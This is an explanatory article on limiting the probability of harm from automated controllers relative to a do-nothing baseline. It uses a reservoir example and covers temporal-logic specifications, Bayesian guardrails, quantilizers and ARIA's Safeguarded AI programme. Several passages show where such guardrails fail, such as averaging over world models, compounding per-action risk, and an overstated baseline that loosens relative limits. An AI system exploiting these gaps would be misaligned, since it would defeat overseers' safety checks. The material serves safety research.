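# Limits on harm relative to doing nothing: difference, ratio and absolute-cap forms

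## What does it mean to limit harm relative to doing nothing?

A safety specification states precisely what an automated system may and may not bring about. It can rarely ban harm outright for a system that acts in the physical world, because no controller of a dam, a power grid or a drug pump can reduce the probability of harm to zero. Designers therefore limit that probability. They can cap it directly, or they can compare it with the probability of the same harm if the system did nothing and limit either the increase or the ratio. The choice determines, among other things, whether a system violates its limit by failing to prevent a foreseeable disaster.

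### Policies, harm events and the do-nothing policy

Suppose an automated controller works the gates of a reservoir above a valley with 1,000 households. If it opens the gates too far in a storm, the river downstream overflows, and if it keeps them shut too long, the reservoir fills and water pours over the top. The controller's job might be to store water for farms or to generate electricity, and keeping the valley dry is a constraint on how it does that job.

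Engineers often describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process, which has three parts. A state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment: the water level, the position of each gate, how wet the ground is and the forecast. An action is something the controller can do in that state, such as raising a gate, lowering it or leaving it alone. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. For instance, the state includes the effect of last week's rain on how wet the ground is now.

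A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. Fixing the policy gives every event in the valley a definite probability. The harm event is the event to be limited, and its definition has to include a period. If a house has a 10% chance of flooding each year, independently of other years, its chance of flooding at least once is about 65% over ten years and 96% over thirty. A limit on "the probability of flooding" is therefore ambiguous unless it states the period. Here the harm event is that a household floods within a year, and p is the probability of that event for a household picked at random from the 1,000.

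Picking a house at random makes p an average, which doesn't show how flooding is distributed across houses and years. A value of 0.10 could describe a valley where all the houses flood together one year in ten, or one where the same 100 low-lying houses flood every year and the rest never do.

Under the do-nothing policy, or no-op, the system takes no action. For the reservoir, this means leaving the gates as they are for the whole year. The dam is still there, and the valley is still at risk because rain still falls and the reservoir still fills. The baseline harm, p_0, is the probability of the harm event under no-op, and the policy harm, p_π, is its probability when the system follows its policy π.

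### Interventional and counterfactual probability

"Compared with doing nothing" can mean two things, and the difference affects what a designer has to know before writing the limit.

Both p_π and p_0 are interventional probabilities, meaning the chance of an outcome if someone puts a given policy in place. In principle, a hydrologist could estimate them by letting the controller operate the gates for many years, leaving the gates alone for many more, and counting the floods in each period.

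A counterfactual probability concerns one particular case, such as whether a house that flooded this year with the controller operating the gates would also have flooded in the same rain if the gates had stayed put. Nobody can observe the answer, because the year happens only once.

In a medical example from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), *Counterfactual harm*, two treatments have the same death rate but differ in the harm they do relative to no treatment. The disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. Both treatments therefore reduce mortality from 50% to 20%. Nobody who takes treatment 1 would have been better off without it, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. According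 to the paper, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

An ordinary trial cannot recover that 10%, however many patients enrol, because it measures death rates in separate treated and untreated groups. If 20% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients die, the share killed by the treatment who would otherwise have lived could be anywhere from zero to 20%. To get a single figure, Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model, which treats each outcome as a fixed function of the action taken and of background factors that vary from case to case. They keep the background factors fixed, change the action and work out the outcome again. For the reservoir, that means replaying the same year of rain in a simulator with the gates untouched. The accuracy of the resulting figure depends on the mechanism in the model, and two models that predict the same flood rates can give different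 figures.

A limit on the difference or the ratio between p_π and p_0 therefore requires only those two interventional probabilities. A limit on the newly harmed share, H, requires comparing each individual house's outcome under the policy with its outcome under no-op, because H is the probability that someone is harmed under the policy who would have been unharmed under no-op.

Richens and colleagues use the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition. It holds that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. They also allow comparisons with something other than inaction, such as a placebo for a drug or standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision. If a human crew worked the reservoir gates before the controller arrived, a comparison with the crew would give a different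 p_0 from a comparison with gates that nobody touches, and every relative limit would change as a result.

### Where the idea enters AI safety

In AI safety the comparison with doing nothing has a prominent place in work on "guaranteed safe" AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss serious failures and the world after deployment may differ from the test. They propose a design with three parts:

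- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world;
- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. In this proposal, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification.

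Much of the AI safety literature expresses desired behaviour as a reward function, a score for the system to maximise. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that reward functions typically cannot express, and name three kinds. Probabilistic temporal logic is a formal language for claims about chance over time, such as "with probability at least 0.99, this house stays dry all year". Causal counterfactual queries are questions such as "would this house have stayed dry if the gates had not moved?" Hyperproperties are properties of several runs taken together, so they can compare a run under the controller with a run under no-op. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and so have no reason to keep optimising. A controller can completely satisfy a limit on flood probability and then turn to storing water.

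All of these guarantees depend on the world model. If the model has at most a small chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proven specification holds in reality for N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^N. With daily steps for a year and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error each day, that probability is about 96.4%. This leaves up to a 3.6% chance of failure, which is larger than many of the limits one would want to prove. A relative limit depends on the model twice, because the model must also predict what would happen if the controller did nothing, and this can't be observed once the controller is running.

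The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set out to build this design. The founding thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA, 2024) gives an example specification that uses the do-nothing policy. A single draw fixes all the unknowns, and the world model runs twice on that draw, once with the AI controller and once with a policy named DoNothing. The probability that anyone is harmed in the controller's run but not in the DoNothing run must stay below one in 10,000. This limits new harm, which differs from limiting p_π − p_0 because the people the controller saves do not offset the people it harms. The limit is also strict because it applies to the whole population at once. If each of 1,000 households had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of new harm, the chance that at least one suffered it would be about 9.5%, far over the limit.

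The formula is an illustration in a funding document, which gives no evidence that any working system has had to meet it. It fits the programme's stated aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple (2024) wrote that specifications developed under the programme should focus particularly on harm the system itself might cause.

ARIA has since changed its plan. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees in safety-critical sectors, as part of a £59 million programme. By November, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had stopped the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved so fast that he expected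 many of the capabilities he had meant to fund to arrive by default.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, which include reservoir controllers. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says this was because the speed of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. Existing projects in that area will continue to their scheduled end, but the new funding, £22 million for eight projects, goes to machine-checked proofs for software and hardware. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, rewrote the programme's thesis in May 2026. She adds on the same page that timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI has become less likely, and that £18 million once meant for machine learning has moved to general tools for modelling and proof. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

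After the rewrite, Ammann's examples of a specification still include a ceiling on the probability of harm, measured "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". That wording is looser than the 2024 formula and would fit a limit on new harm, on the difference between two probabilities, or on their ratio. The programme's present work will probably not require a choice among these, because security proofs tend to have no baseline. For example, Dalrymple's favoured demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, and a proof that a firewall never passes a forbidden message is an absolute claim.

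### The three forms

The absolute cap, p_π ≤ δ, requires that the probability of harm under the policy not exceed a fixed number δ, regardless of the baseline. It protects people whatever the cause of the danger. A family whose kitchen floods suffers the same loss whether the controller or the rain caused it. A cap is also the simplest form to check, since it requires only one probability and no agreement on what doing nothing means. Regulators in other fields take this approach when they use what Dalrymple and colleagues call a societal risk curve, which sets how many adverse events of each size society will accept per year.

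The difference bound, p_π − p_0 ≤ ε, lets the policy add at most a fixed amount to the probability of harm. The ratio bound, p_π ≤ ρ·p_0 with ρ at least 1, lets the policy multiply that probability by at most a fixed factor. Both hold the system responsible only for what it changes, which seems a fair standard for a controller placed in a valley that is already dangerous. A practical advantage is that the do-nothing policy always meets a relative limit, because it adds nothing to the baseline and multiplies it by one, so a designer knows from the start that at least one policy complies. With an absolute cap, there may be no policy that complies if the valley is dangerous enough and the gates can do little about it.

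A difference bound allows the same added risk everywhere. In a valley of 1,000 households, an ε of 0.01 allows up to ten more flooded households a year, whether the valley was safe or dangerous before. A ratio bound scales the allowance to the risk people already live with, so a system in a safe place may add only a little. In everyday speech, "one per cent more risk" can mean either kind of increase. For a house with a 10% chance of flooding, it can mean a rise to 11% (a difference) or to 10.1% (a ratio).

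The cap treats inaction differently from both relative forms. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional law, a robot may not, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Richens and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a robot that stands by has caused harm or merely failed to do good. This ambiguity doesn't affect compliance with a cap, which depends only on the final probability of harm. A system that stands by from the start complies with a difference or ratio bound, however many people it could have saved.

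We can compare the forms by setting the reservoir's limits at δ = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1.1 and applying them to three versions of the valley.

| Valley | Baseline harm, p_0 | Households expected to flood in a year under no-op |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding very unlikely | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Flooding fairly common | 0.10 | 100 |
| Flooding very likely | 0.90 | 900 |

The cap allows an expected ten flooded households per year in total, the difference bound allows ten more than under no-op, and the ratio bound allows a tenth more than under no-op. In the middle valley, where 100 households would be expected to flood under no-op, both relative limits are 110. The cap is still ten, so the controller would have to prevent at least 90 of those 100 floods, and leaving the gates alone would violate the cap.

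The difference and ratio bounds agree here only because of the numbers chosen. They set the same ceiling only where p_0 = ε/(ρ − 1), which here is exactly 0.10. The ratio bound is tighter when p_0 is below that value, and the difference bound is tighter when p_0 is above it.

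## How is each form written down and enforced?

To enforce one of these limits, a designer first has to write it in a language that lets software check it against a model of the valley, and such languages already exist. Enforcement is harder because the model may be wrong, and the main method that needs no model fails when harm is compared with doing nothing.

### The absolute cap in temporal logic

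A designer can write the cap in the temporal logic PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). Its main operator, P≤δ(φ), is true in a state if a run starting there has a probability of at most δ of satisfying φ. The formula φ describes a whole run, such as "the house floods at some point".

A harm event has a fixed period, so these descriptions need time limits. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, build them from a single operator, "until". The formula "A until B, within T steps" is true of a run if B holds at some step up to T and A holds at every step before that. "Eventually", written F, is the special case in which A is trivially true, so F≤T B means that B happens by step T. With one step per day, the reservoir's cap is:

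P≤0.01(F≤365 flooded)

The label "flooded" marks every state in which the chosen house has taken in water. Because p refers to a random household, the model has to pick the house at random before the first day.

Software can check the cap for a fixed policy by working backwards from the end of the year. On the last day, the chance of flooding is one in states where the house is already wet and zero in all others. On each earlier day, the chance in a dry state is the average of the next day's values, weighted by the transition probabilities under the policy. After 365 rounds, the value for the starting state is p_π. The software can also run the calculation with the most dangerous action in every state instead of the policy's own. If the result is no more than 0.01, the cap holds whatever the controller does. If the safest actions give more than 0.01, no policy complies.

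### A guardrail for an uncertain model

The backward calculation is only as accurate as its transition probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system can guarantee when it has many candidate models, called theories, and doesn't know which is true. The paper's guardrail checks each proposed action at the moment of decision and rejects it if its probability of harm might exceed a threshold.

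Averaging the risk over the theories doesn't guarantee that the true risk is below the cap. For example, if the chance of harm from opening a gate is zero under nine of ten equally plausible theories and 0.08 under the tenth, the average is 0.008. That passes a cap of 0.01, but if the tenth theory is true, the real risk is eight times the cap. Using the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but then any far-fetched theory could block every action. The guardrail therefore has to weigh how pessimistic a theory is against how plausible it is.

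The guardrail measures a theory's plausibility by its Bayesian posterior weight. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which rises or falls depending on how well the theory predicts the data. Let w be a theory's current weight and h the probability of harm it assigns to the proposed action. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product w × h. After enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its weight is no larger, so its h must be at least the true harm probability. The theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough.

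A controller's data are not independent draws, since its own actions influence what it observes next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a limit on how implausible the true theory can come to look. With probability at least 1 − γ, its weight never drops below γ times its prior weight, however long the data continue. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. That combined weight can't exceed one, so any theory with a weight of at least κ stays in. If κ is smaller than γ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − γ, at every step and for every action:

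true harm probability ≤ highest h among the theories kept

The guardrail rejects an action when the right-hand side exceeds the threshold. A simpler version skips the ranking and divides the largest w × h by γ times the true theory's prior weight. With γ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.01, this multiplies the largest w × h by 2,000, which will often push the bound above one.

All of this assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero, that someone has defined harm as a yes-or-no event, and that the system can compute the weights. Exact computation is infeasible for realistic lists of theories. Bengio and colleagues list efficient estimation as an open problem, along with the errors of the neural networks that would do the estimating.

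They tested the guardrail on a toy gambling problem. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chose one of ten slot-machine arms. A string of ten zeros and ones, unknown to the agent, determined each arm's average payout. Each of the 1,024 possible strings was a theory, and all had equal prior weight. Any payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the episode, so the arms that paid best were also the most dangerous.

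Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with κ close to 1 rejected few actions, and the machine often exploded. With κ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With intermediate values of κ, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the average prediction. Since each theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, a guarantee that holds with 95% probability requires κ below about 0.00005, and the theorem provides no guarantee once κ exceeds 1/1,024. The guardrail is therefore overcautious at the settings the theorem covers. With a large κ, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

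Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns compounds to about 93%. A per-action threshold is a different limit from a cap over a period. To keep the risk over a year within 0.01, a controller that decides once a day and takes the full permitted risk each time needs a daily threshold of about 0.0000275.

The guardrail also relies on refusal being safe. In the gambling problem, the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. At a dam, rejecting every gate movement leaves the gates as they are, which has its own probability of flooding.

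The same idea could enforce a relative limit, although the paper doesn't apply it to one. If the true theory is in the set, the highest value of any quantity across the set, including p_π − p_0, is at least its true value. But the guardrail has to subtract within each theory before taking the highest value. Suppose one theory gives p_π = 0.03 and p_0 = 0.01, and another gives 0.12 for both. The cautious estimate of each probability is 0.12, and subtracting one from the other suggests that the controller adds no risk. If the first theory is true, the controller adds 0.02, twice the example's limit.

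### The difference bound and the causal-effect operator

PCTL's operator compares one probability with a constant, so it has no place for p_0. Kazemi and Paoletti extend it to a language they call PCFTL, for Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic. One new operator, I@t.P, gives the probability of a formula after a change I to the system, such as a switch of policy. Another, the causal-effect operator Δ, subtracts the probability under one policy from the probability under another. The reservoir's difference bound becomes:

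Δ@0(π, no-op).P≤0.01(F≤365 flooded)

The formula is true if p_π − p_0, measured from the current state, is at most 0.01. A designer could demand an improvement by making the threshold negative. For example, a threshold of −0.05 would require the controller to reduce the probability of flooding by at least five percentage points compared with doing nothing. The result depends on the current state, so a controller that passes when the reservoir is half empty may fail when it is full. A single figure for all conditions requires an average over starting states, which has to be calculated outside the formula.

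The number after the @ is how many steps back the policy changes. With @0, the policy changes now and the query is forward-looking. Both probabilities are interventional, and the past matters only through the current state. With @90, the query is retrospective and computes what the probability would have been if the policy had changed 90 days ago, given what actually happened since then. The software keeps the random events that fit the observed days, replays them under the other policy and draws new random events from today onwards.

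Extending a comparison of two policies past the present can change the result. In Kazemi and Paoletti's example, a robot hits no obstacle on its actual path and would have hit none under a different policy. A comparison that stops at the present would rate the policies as equally safe, even though the second would have left the robot in a different place, with a different chance of hitting something later.

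PCFTL uses a structural causal model with random noise as the background factors. Many such models produce the same transition probabilities but can give different answers to retrospective queries. Suppose a house floods with probability 0.11 under the controller and 0.10 under no-op, and let a random number between 0 and 1 represent the year's weather. In one model, the house floods under no-op if the number is below 0.10 and under the controller if it is below 0.11. Ten out of every eleven houses that flood under the controller would then have flooded anyway. In another model, the house floods under no-op if the number is below 0.10 and under the controller if it is above 0.89, so none of the houses that flood under the controller would have flooded anyway. Both models match every flood rate that anyone could measure, but the newly harmed share, H, is 0.01 in the first and 0.11 in the second.

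Kazemi and Paoletti resolve this by choosing a type of model with counterfactual stability, which means that the observed outcome stays the same unless the change of policy makes some other outcome relatively more likely. In the example, switching from the controller to no-op makes staying dry more likely, so a house that stayed dry under the controller must also stay dry under no-op. For a single yes-or-no outcome, H then takes its lowest possible value, 0.01. The assumption may be reasonable, but it favours the controller, and no flood record could refute it. Some uncertainty remains even within the chosen model, because many values of the noise lead to the same observed step. The software samples noise values and discards those that don't fit that step, which gives a probability for what would have happened.

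The forward-looking difference bound avoids this problem, since p_π − p_0 is 0.01 in both models. The choice of model can still greatly reduce the number of simulations needed, because Kazemi and Paoletti run both policies on the same noise and average the differences. At these flood rates, estimating a gap of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.0025 takes about 30,000 separate runs of each policy. If the two policies share the same weather and the first model holds, about 1,600 paired runs are enough.

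Their first test used a 4 × 4 grid. A simulated agent had to reach a goal within ten moves without entering an unsafe region, and one time in ten it moved at random instead of following its policy. They wrote a deliberately less safe policy by hand and computed an optimal one. They then estimated how likely runs observed under the first policy would have been to succeed under the second. They did this 1,000 times, each with 100 observed runs and 20 sets of noise values per run. As expected, the estimated success probabilities were clearly higher under the optimal policy, and lower when the switch to it came one move later. This experiment tests the I@t.P operator but not Δ.

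Another test did use Δ, in four grid environments with neural-network policies. One policy had trained for 10 million steps and the other for 200. In each environment, at two different switching points, the software tested whether the undertrained policy was more likely to succeed, and each time it needed only 50 to 100 simulated runs to reject this. Policies this different are easy to tell apart, so the result gives little indication of how many runs it would take to distinguish 0.11 from 0.10.

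### The ratio bound as a linear inequality

PCFTL's Δ gives both probabilities equal weight, so it can't express a ratio bound directly. But the ratio bound p_π ≤ ρ·p_0 can be rewritten as p_π − ρ·p_0 ≤ 0, which is no more complicated than the difference bound. All three limits can be written this way, with p_π minus some multiple of p_0 (zero for the absolute cap) kept at or below a constant.

| Limit | Multiplier of p_π | Multiplier of p_0 | Right-hand side |
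|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | 1 | 0 | δ |
| Difference bound | 1 | −1 | ε |
| Ratio bound | 1 | −ρ | 0 |

Each row is a linear inequality in two reachability probabilities, which are the chances of ever entering a given set of states. If the state includes a count of the days, "flooded within the year" is also such a set. Limits with both a multiplier and an added allowance, such as those in differential privacy, also have this form.

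*Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for inequalities of this kind. Its examples include one probability being at least twice another, and one being "10% higher" than another, meaning higher by 0.1. The method turns each probability into an expected reward. For the ratio bound, a run under the controller receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches a flooded state, and a run under no-op receives −ρ for the same event. The expected rewards are p_π and −ρ·p_0. The software adds them and compares the total with zero. With p_π = 0.12, p_0 = 0.10 and ρ = 1.1, the total is 0.12 − 0.11 = 0.01, which is greater than zero, so the controller violates the limit.

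The software can search over all policies and report whether any breaks the inequality, so the designer doesn't have to supply a particular policy to test. For a comparison with doing nothing, the designer has to keep the baseline out of that search, or the software will look for the baseline policy that makes the controller look worst. One way is to add a second copy of the valley in which the only action is to leave the gates alone. Every policy behaves identically in that copy, so its flood probability is always p_0, and the model only doubles in size. Kazemi and Paoletti similarly note that a forward-looking query with their Δ operator is a special case of a two-policy property in which each policy has only one option.

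Checking takes little computation because the two probabilities don't interact, so once the policies are fixed, the software can compute each one separately on the original model. When each probability has its own policy, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. By contrast, checking formulas in general languages for comparing several runs is undecidable for Markov decision processes, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. On the benchmark problems that both could handle, Gerlach and colleagues found that their program was orders of magnitude faster than solvers for the general languages.

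One example from Gerlach and colleagues is an approximate equality, which is a difference bound applied in both directions. John von Neumann described a way to get a fair coin toss from a biased coin: toss it twice, take the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. This works if the bias is constant. Gerlach and colleagues let the probability of one side vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss, in any pattern. The program established that the two outcomes may then not be equally likely, but their probabilities never differ by more than 0.05.

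In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) extend the method to several inequalities that must hold together. A designer could use it to look for a single policy that satisfies both a difference bound and a cap. The running time is still polynomial for these inequalities if a run can never leave the target states, as when a house counts as flooded for the rest of the year. They tested such combinations on two procedures for simulating a die with biased coins, again with a bias between 0.59 and 0.61. One procedure could bring the probabilities of all six outcomes to within 0.13 of each other, and the other only to within 0.15.

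The method's exact calculation can be slow, and its faster approximate version may return "inconclusive" if the total is too close to the threshold. The method also can't check a limit on H, such as ARIA's 2024 formula, because it computes the two probabilities separately.

### Limiting how far a policy strays from a base policy

All of these checks require a model of the valley. Another approach restricts how far a new policy may depart from a base policy whose safety record is known. If the new policy never chooses any action much more often than the base policy does, it can't cause harm much more often either, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

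The simplest version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016). It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often human operators choose each gate setting. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the system's goal, keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities.

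Let b(a) be the base probability of action a, and c(a) its expected cost, which must not be negative. The quantilizer picks a kept action with probability b(a)/q and any other action with probability zero. (An action on the boundary may fall partly inside the fraction, which makes its probability smaller than b(a)/q.) No action therefore has a probability above b(a)/q, and summing over all actions gives:

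expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

If c(a) is the probability of the harm event, this is a ratio bound with ρ = 1/q, measured against the base distribution. Sampling from the best tenth of the operators' choices can increase the probability of flooding at most tenfold. A bound of 1.1 requires q of about 0.91, so the quantilizer may discard only the lowest-scoring 9% of the distribution. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions are among those that score best. This could happen at the reservoir, because a controller scored on how much water it stores will rank nearly full settings highly.

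A controller makes many decisions, and the factor applies to each. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, work out the consequences for a whole run. They require that in every state the new policy's probability for each action be at most α times the base policy's probability, with α at least 1. The probability of a run is a product of the chance of its starting state, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. Since only the policy has changed, the environment's terms are the same for both policies. Over T decisions, no run can become more than α^T times as likely. Adding up all the runs that end in harm gives:

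ε_task = ε_base·α^T

Here ε_base is an upper bound on the probability of harm under the base policy, and ε_task is the resulting bound for the new policy. The restriction on actions enforces a ratio bound with ρ = α^T. Multiplying ρ by ε_base gives a fixed ceiling on the new policy's probability of harm, like an absolute cap.

The bound grows exponentially with T. With T = 100 and α = 1.01, the factor is about 2.7. With α = 1.1 it is about 13,800, so the bound exceeds one and is useless unless ε_base is below about 0.00007. Keeping the factor at 1.1 over 100 decisions would require an α of about 1.00095. T is the number of decisions, not the elapsed time, so a controller that acts less often gets a better guarantee. At α = 1.01, a year of daily decisions gives a factor of about 38, and a year of weekly decisions gives about 1.7.

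The value of ε_base comes from test runs. If N independent runs of the base policy produce no harm, then the probability of harm is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. A similar formula allows for a few failures. The paper accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of error. At that confidence level, 10,000 harmless runs would show only that the probability of harm is below about 0.0016.

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a circular hazard. They reduced the number of decisions to suit the bound, first by having the robot choose actions a tenth as often and then by shortening the maximum run from 100 decisions to 21. They estimated ε_base at 0.009 from about 10,000 runs. They then tried two ways to make the robot faster. The first took a policy that had learned to drive straight at the goal, ignoring the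 hazard, and replaced its choice at each step with the closest permitted distribution over actions. The second also applied the restriction during training.

As α rose from 1 to about 1.25, the theoretical bound rose from 0.009 to 1, while bounds calculated from 1,000 test runs stayed at about 0.025. Much of that 0.025 is probably due to the smaller sample, since 1,000 flawless runs would give a bound of about 0.016 at the same confidence level. For the policy trained under the restriction, the bound was still 0.025 at α = 100. The policy that had ignored the hazard became much more dangerous at that setting, and its average path ran through the hazard.

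The theory's guarantees are therefore far weaker than the test results, and they hold only for values of α that allow little improvement. At α = 1.12, where the bound was about 0.1, successful runs took 13.7 steps on average, compared with 14.0 under the base policy. At α = 100, the policy trained under the restriction took 12.0 steps, but the theory guarantees nothing at that value.

Neither method can use doing nothing as its base policy. At the reservoir, no-op leaves the gates alone with probability one, so every other action has probability zero. The new policy's probability of opening a gate can then be at most α × 0, which is zero however large α is, so the controller can only do nothing. A quantilizer has the same problem, because the best tenth of a distribution that contains one action is that action. The version of SPoRt in the experiments represents actions as bell curves and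 requires the new curve to be narrower than the base curve, which is impossible if the base policy has no spread.

A designer could avoid this by using a randomized base policy, for example one that leaves the gates alone on 95% of days and moves them at random on the other 5%. With α = 1.1, the controller could then move the gates on at most 5.5% of days. To allow movement every day, α would have to be at least 20. The comparison would also no longer be with doing nothing, since occasional random gate movements have their own flood risk, which may be well above p_0.

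A limit on action probabilities is sufficient but not necessary for a ratio bound on harm. A controller that raises a gate by one centimetre each morning might leave the probability of flooding exactly at p_0 and so meet any ratio bound. Its policy ratio relative to a strict no-op is still infinite, because the no-op never raises the gate. To enforce a ratio bound relative to doing nothing, the designer has to use a model to compute p_π and p_0.

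### Where the difference and ratio bounds cross

With both probabilities in hand, checking one relative limit takes no more work than checking the other. Which one is stricter depends on the baseline, and the crossing point comes from subtracting the difference bound's ceiling from the ratio bound's:

ρ·p_0 − (p_0 + ε) = (ρ − 1)·p_0 − ε

For ρ above 1, the ratio bound is stricter than the difference bound when p_0 is below ε/(ρ − 1) and looser when p_0 is above it. In the example, the two ceilings are equal at a baseline of 0.10, where both allow a policy harm of 0.11.

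Lowering ρ from 1.1 to 1.05 moves the crossing point from 0.10 to 0.20, and raising ρ to 2 moves it to 0.01. If ε is at least ρ − 1, the crossing point is at least 1, and the ratio bound is stricter in every valley where flooding is not already certain.

An error in the baseline changes the limits set by the difference and ratio bounds, but the absolute cap stays at 0.01. If the model's estimate of p_0 is 0.12 and the true value is 0.10, the difference bound allows 0.13 and the ratio bound allows 0.132, when both should allow 0.11. A designer who overstates the danger of doing nothing therefore gives the controller more room under either relative limit, and slightly more under the ratio bound than under the difference bound.

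## What does each form permit when harm is very unlikely without the system?

In the safest of the three example valleys, p_0 is 0.0001, or one flooded household every ten years on average. The example limits (δ = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1.1) give very different ceilings there.

| Limit | Highest permitted p_π | Expected flooded households a year | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
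| Difference bound | 0.0101 | 10.1 | 101 |
| Ratio bound | 0.00011 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

Under the cap or the difference bound, a controller could increase flooding from one household per decade to about a hundred per decade and still comply. The ratio bound allows one extra flooded household per century.

A flooded kitchen costs a family the same in any valley, which is a reason to allow the same number of extra floods everywhere. But people in a safe valley may well have built on low ground without insurance or flood walls, having had no reason to do otherwise, so they would be badly prepared for a hundredfold increase in floods.

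The ratio bound also relies on p_0, which is hard to know. If all 1,000 houses flood together, a p_0 of 0.0001 means one flood in 10,000 years, and no valley has records that long. If the model's estimate of p_0 is 0.001, ten times too high, the ratio bound allows 0.0011, eleven times the true baseline. The same error raises the difference bound's ceiling only from 0.0101 to 0.011.

### Harm that only the system could cause

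Some harms cannot happen unless the system acts. Suppose the harm is someone on the riverbed below the dam being swept away when a gate opens. Under no-op the gates never move, so p_0 is exactly zero. The cap and the difference bound become the same limit, p_π ≤ 0.01. The ratio bound becomes p_π ≤ ρ × 0, which bans every policy with any chance of harm, however large ρ is. The newly harmed share, H, equals p_π because everyone harmed under the policy would have been safe under no-op.

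There is a good case for such a ban. Without the system, none of these people would have been swept away, so it is wholly responsible for their deaths. Any ceiling above zero permits some of these deaths. If 1,000 dams each have a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone every year, about one of them will do so each decade. Several philosophers have defended prohibitions that no benefit can override. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) cites Immanuel Kant on breaking promises, Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent and, on Huemer's reading, Robert Nozick on violating rights against coercion.

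A ban is also easier to verify in a model than a small positive limit. The software only has to check whether any possible sequence of events ends in harm, without considering how likely each step is. If the gate motor is too slow to make the river rise faster than a person can walk out of it, the model contains no such sequence, and errors in its probabilities don't affect the result.

### The paralysis objection

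Outside a model, hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero. The motor could malfunction, or the person on the riverbed could have a broken leg. A controller bound by the ban could never open a gate, so the farms would get no water.

Huemer describes three options for someone who accepts an absolute prohibition but can't be sure whether an action would break it. She could rule out every action that has any chance of breaking it. If the prohibition is on breaking promises, this rules out every action, because any action might break a promise she has forgotten. She could instead rule out only actions that are certain to break the prohibition, but almost nothing is certain, so it would almost never apply. Or she could rule out any action whose probability of breaking the prohibition is above some threshold t, whatever the action's benefits.

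If the probability of harm without the system is zero, the ratio bound rules out any chance of harm, while the cap and the difference bound allow it up to a threshold t. Huemer objects to thresholds because small risks add up. Two acts may each fall just below t, and so be permissible separately, while doing both takes the total above t. In his example of criminal trials, a court that convicts on less than certainty may rarely punish an innocent person, but a whole justice system that convicts this way is virtually certain to punish someone innocent.

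A limit on a whole policy over a fixed period partly avoids this, because all of a controller's gate movements in a year count against the same 0.01 limit. But the problem returns when there are many controllers. If 100 dams each have their own controller with a 0.009 chance of killing someone in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death that year is about 60%.

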